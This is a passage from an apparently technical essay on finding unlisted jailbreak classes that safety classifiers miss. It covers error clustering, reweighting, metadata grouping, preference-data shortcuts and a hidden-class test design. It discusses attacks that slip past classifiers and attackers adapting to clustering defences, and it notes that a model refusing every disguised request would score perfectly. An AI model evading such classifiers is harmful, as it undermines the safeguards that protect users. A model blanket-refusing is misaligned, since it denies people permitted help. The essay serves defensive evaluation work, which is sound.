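Reading the errors is more promising. If the other errors divide evenly between misses and false alarms, the class makes up 80 of 1,079 misses, or 7.4%. A reviewer would need to read about 70 misses, on average, to see five members of the class, compared with about 130 examples from the combined error set or 5,000 from the whole dataset.

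Suppose clustering then groups 60 of the 80 failures together, and reviewers confirm them. Repeating only these 60 examples 50 times gives the class 3.0% of the training weight and leaves the wrong labels with 1.0%. This gives the class more weight, and the wrong labels far less, than repeating every error did.

### When the procedure can work

The class's share of the error set is

n · f / (n · f + (N − n) · g)

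Here n is the size of the class, N is the size of the dataset, f is the model's failure rate on the class, and g is its failure rate on everything else. A small class's share of the error set is roughly f/g times its share of the dataset, or 40 times in the example.

If n is zero, the class gets no weight, whatever the multiplier. The model must also fail on the class more often than on other examples for the class's share to rise. If the model failed on only 2% of the class, the error set would contain about two members of the class, and the class's share would still be 0.1%.

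The formula assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators had marked all 100 attacks as harmless, the 80 the model missed would count as correct answers. The 20 it flagged would count as false alarms, and upweighting those 20 would train it to let such attacks through. If the traffic is unlabeled, people first have to label at least a sample of the requests.

People also need to see the pattern, so the members must be similar enough for the clustering method to group them. If reviewers look only at clusters with at least 30 members, as Sangfor's do, and clustering puts three quarters of a class's failures in one cluster, a class with an 80% failure rate needs at least 50 examples in the data.

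Attackers can also adapt to defenses that use clustering, as Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*.

### Language, date, product and account

Another way to divide the data is to use auxiliary information. The method of Lin and colleagues requires a recorded fact that adds nothing about whether a request is harmful once the request's content is known, and that varies with how reliable the shortcut is.

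The date of a request can nearly meet both conditions. Piet and colleagues assume that a request's correct label stays the same over time, while the jailbreaks in circulation change. If the company changes its rules, that assumption fails, and a developer should relabel the older examples before comparing periods.

Grouping by product is riskier because the right answer may depend on the product. A request that is acceptable in a tool for security professionals may not be acceptable in an app for children. Grouping by language can expose attacks that work only in translation, but annotators may also make more mistakes in some languages. An account's history can connect many attempts at the same attack, but it may also reveal the user's intent, which helps determine whether a request is harmful. Account data also raise privacy concerns.

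A fact that fails the conditions for automatic training can still help people interpret clusters. If most of a cluster's misses came from one product in the same week, reviewers would know where to look for a cause.

Fomin proposes a measure, retention, that could use the same facts. It tests whether a feature stays important when one dataset is missing:

rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ(without i) / wⱼ

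wⱼ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature j after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ(without i) is its weight after training without dataset i. If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.125, so its value depends heavily on that dataset. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model. A developer could leave out a month, language or product instead of a dataset. But each part should contain both harmful and harmless requests, since otherwise its identity gives away the answer.

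### How preference data differ

In preference data, an "error" means only that the reward model ranked two responses differently from the person who chose between them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that this can happen because of unrecorded characteristics of the people or because of different criteria. A cluster of errors may therefore come from people with different values, and upweighting it would change whose preferences the model follows.

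If most people choose the unsafe response, the reward model learns to agree with them, so a harmful preference may not appear among its errors. Movva and colleagues therefore look for what predicts people's choices instead of where a model fails. They turn both responses in a pair into vectors, subtract one from the other, and use a sparse autoencoder to find 32 recurring differences. A language model names these differences, and a regression estimates how each one affects the choice, after controlling for length.

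On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' responses, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the HH-RLHF dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points, so mixing the two datasets would train a model on conflicting preferences. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly showed the refusal pattern, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other abilities.

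This is good evidence that naming an unlisted pattern can lead to a useful correction. But the method can't measure a preference for a difference that never occurs within a pair. If both responses always comply with a certain disguised request, the data can't show whether people would have preferred a refusal. A developer would have to generate pairs whose responses differ in this way and collect new votes.

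Other methods for preference data either need a list of groups or shortcuts in advance or don't produce one. *TPO* (2026) describes a version of Group DRO that needs a group label for every comparison. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes a penalty on reward models whose scores correlate with features chosen in advance, such as length or excessive agreement. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of DPO that needs no groups and minimizes the worst-case loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data. This protects against moderate shifts in preferences but doesn't identify the people or requests behind them.

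### A hidden-class test

Developers can test the procedure by hiding a known attack class in a dataset that has attack labels. In the first stage, they would delete that class's group label everywhere, including in the validation data, but keep the requests and their correct answers. A team that doesn't know which class is hidden would then run all five steps.

In the second stage, the developers would also remove the requests themselves from the training and validation data, then repeat the procedure. The error set can no longer contain the class, so any accuracy on the class must come from generalization. The further this accuracy falls below the first-stage result, the more valuable the examples were. The developers could then mix the removed requests into unlabeled traffic to test whether a novelty search or human review finds them.

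They would need three measurements:

- Recall is the share of the hidden class's examples that end up in a group the reviewers name.
- Precision is the share of that group that really belongs to the hidden class.
- Accuracy on the class is the share of new requests from it that the retrained model handles correctly.

In the worked example, if the confirmed cluster contained 60 members of the class and 40 other requests, both recall and precision would be 60%. The developers should also measure false alarms on harmless requests in the same disguise, because a model that refuses every request in that disguise would have perfect accuracy on the attack.

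The developers should mainly compare the procedure with random review. Both teams should read the same number of requests and have the same budget for new examples and training. A random sample of 500 of the 100,000 examples has only a 39% chance of containing any members of the class, whereas 500 randomly chosen misses would contain about 37. Random review of the misses is therefore a much stronger baseline, and the developers should test it too. If it works as well as the full procedure, clustering isn't worth the trouble for a class of that size.

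The choice of hidden class can make the test too easy. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors on twelve labeled attack families, which could be used in the test. The prompts in one family share the same underlying request and differ mainly in their endings, so clustering could find that family by its subject alone. The researchers also built a version with 850 different requests, which would be a fairer choice.

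Hiding a whole dataset would cause a different problem, because it would hide the dataset's formatting along with the attack. The developers should draw the hidden class from several sources or put all the requests in a common format. They should also include a recently invented disguise, since the published ones may be in the training data of a language model that helps describe the clusters.

One trial isn't enough, because the hidden class may be easy to find or may resemble the listed ones. The developers should hide each available class in turn and report the worst result as well as the average. Each class also needs a few hundred test requests, since accuracy measured on only 20 is unreliable.

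Some trials should have no hidden class, and others should contain a planted group of mislabeled harmless requests. The developers can count how often reviewers report new attack classes in these trials to estimate how many of the procedure's discoveries are false.
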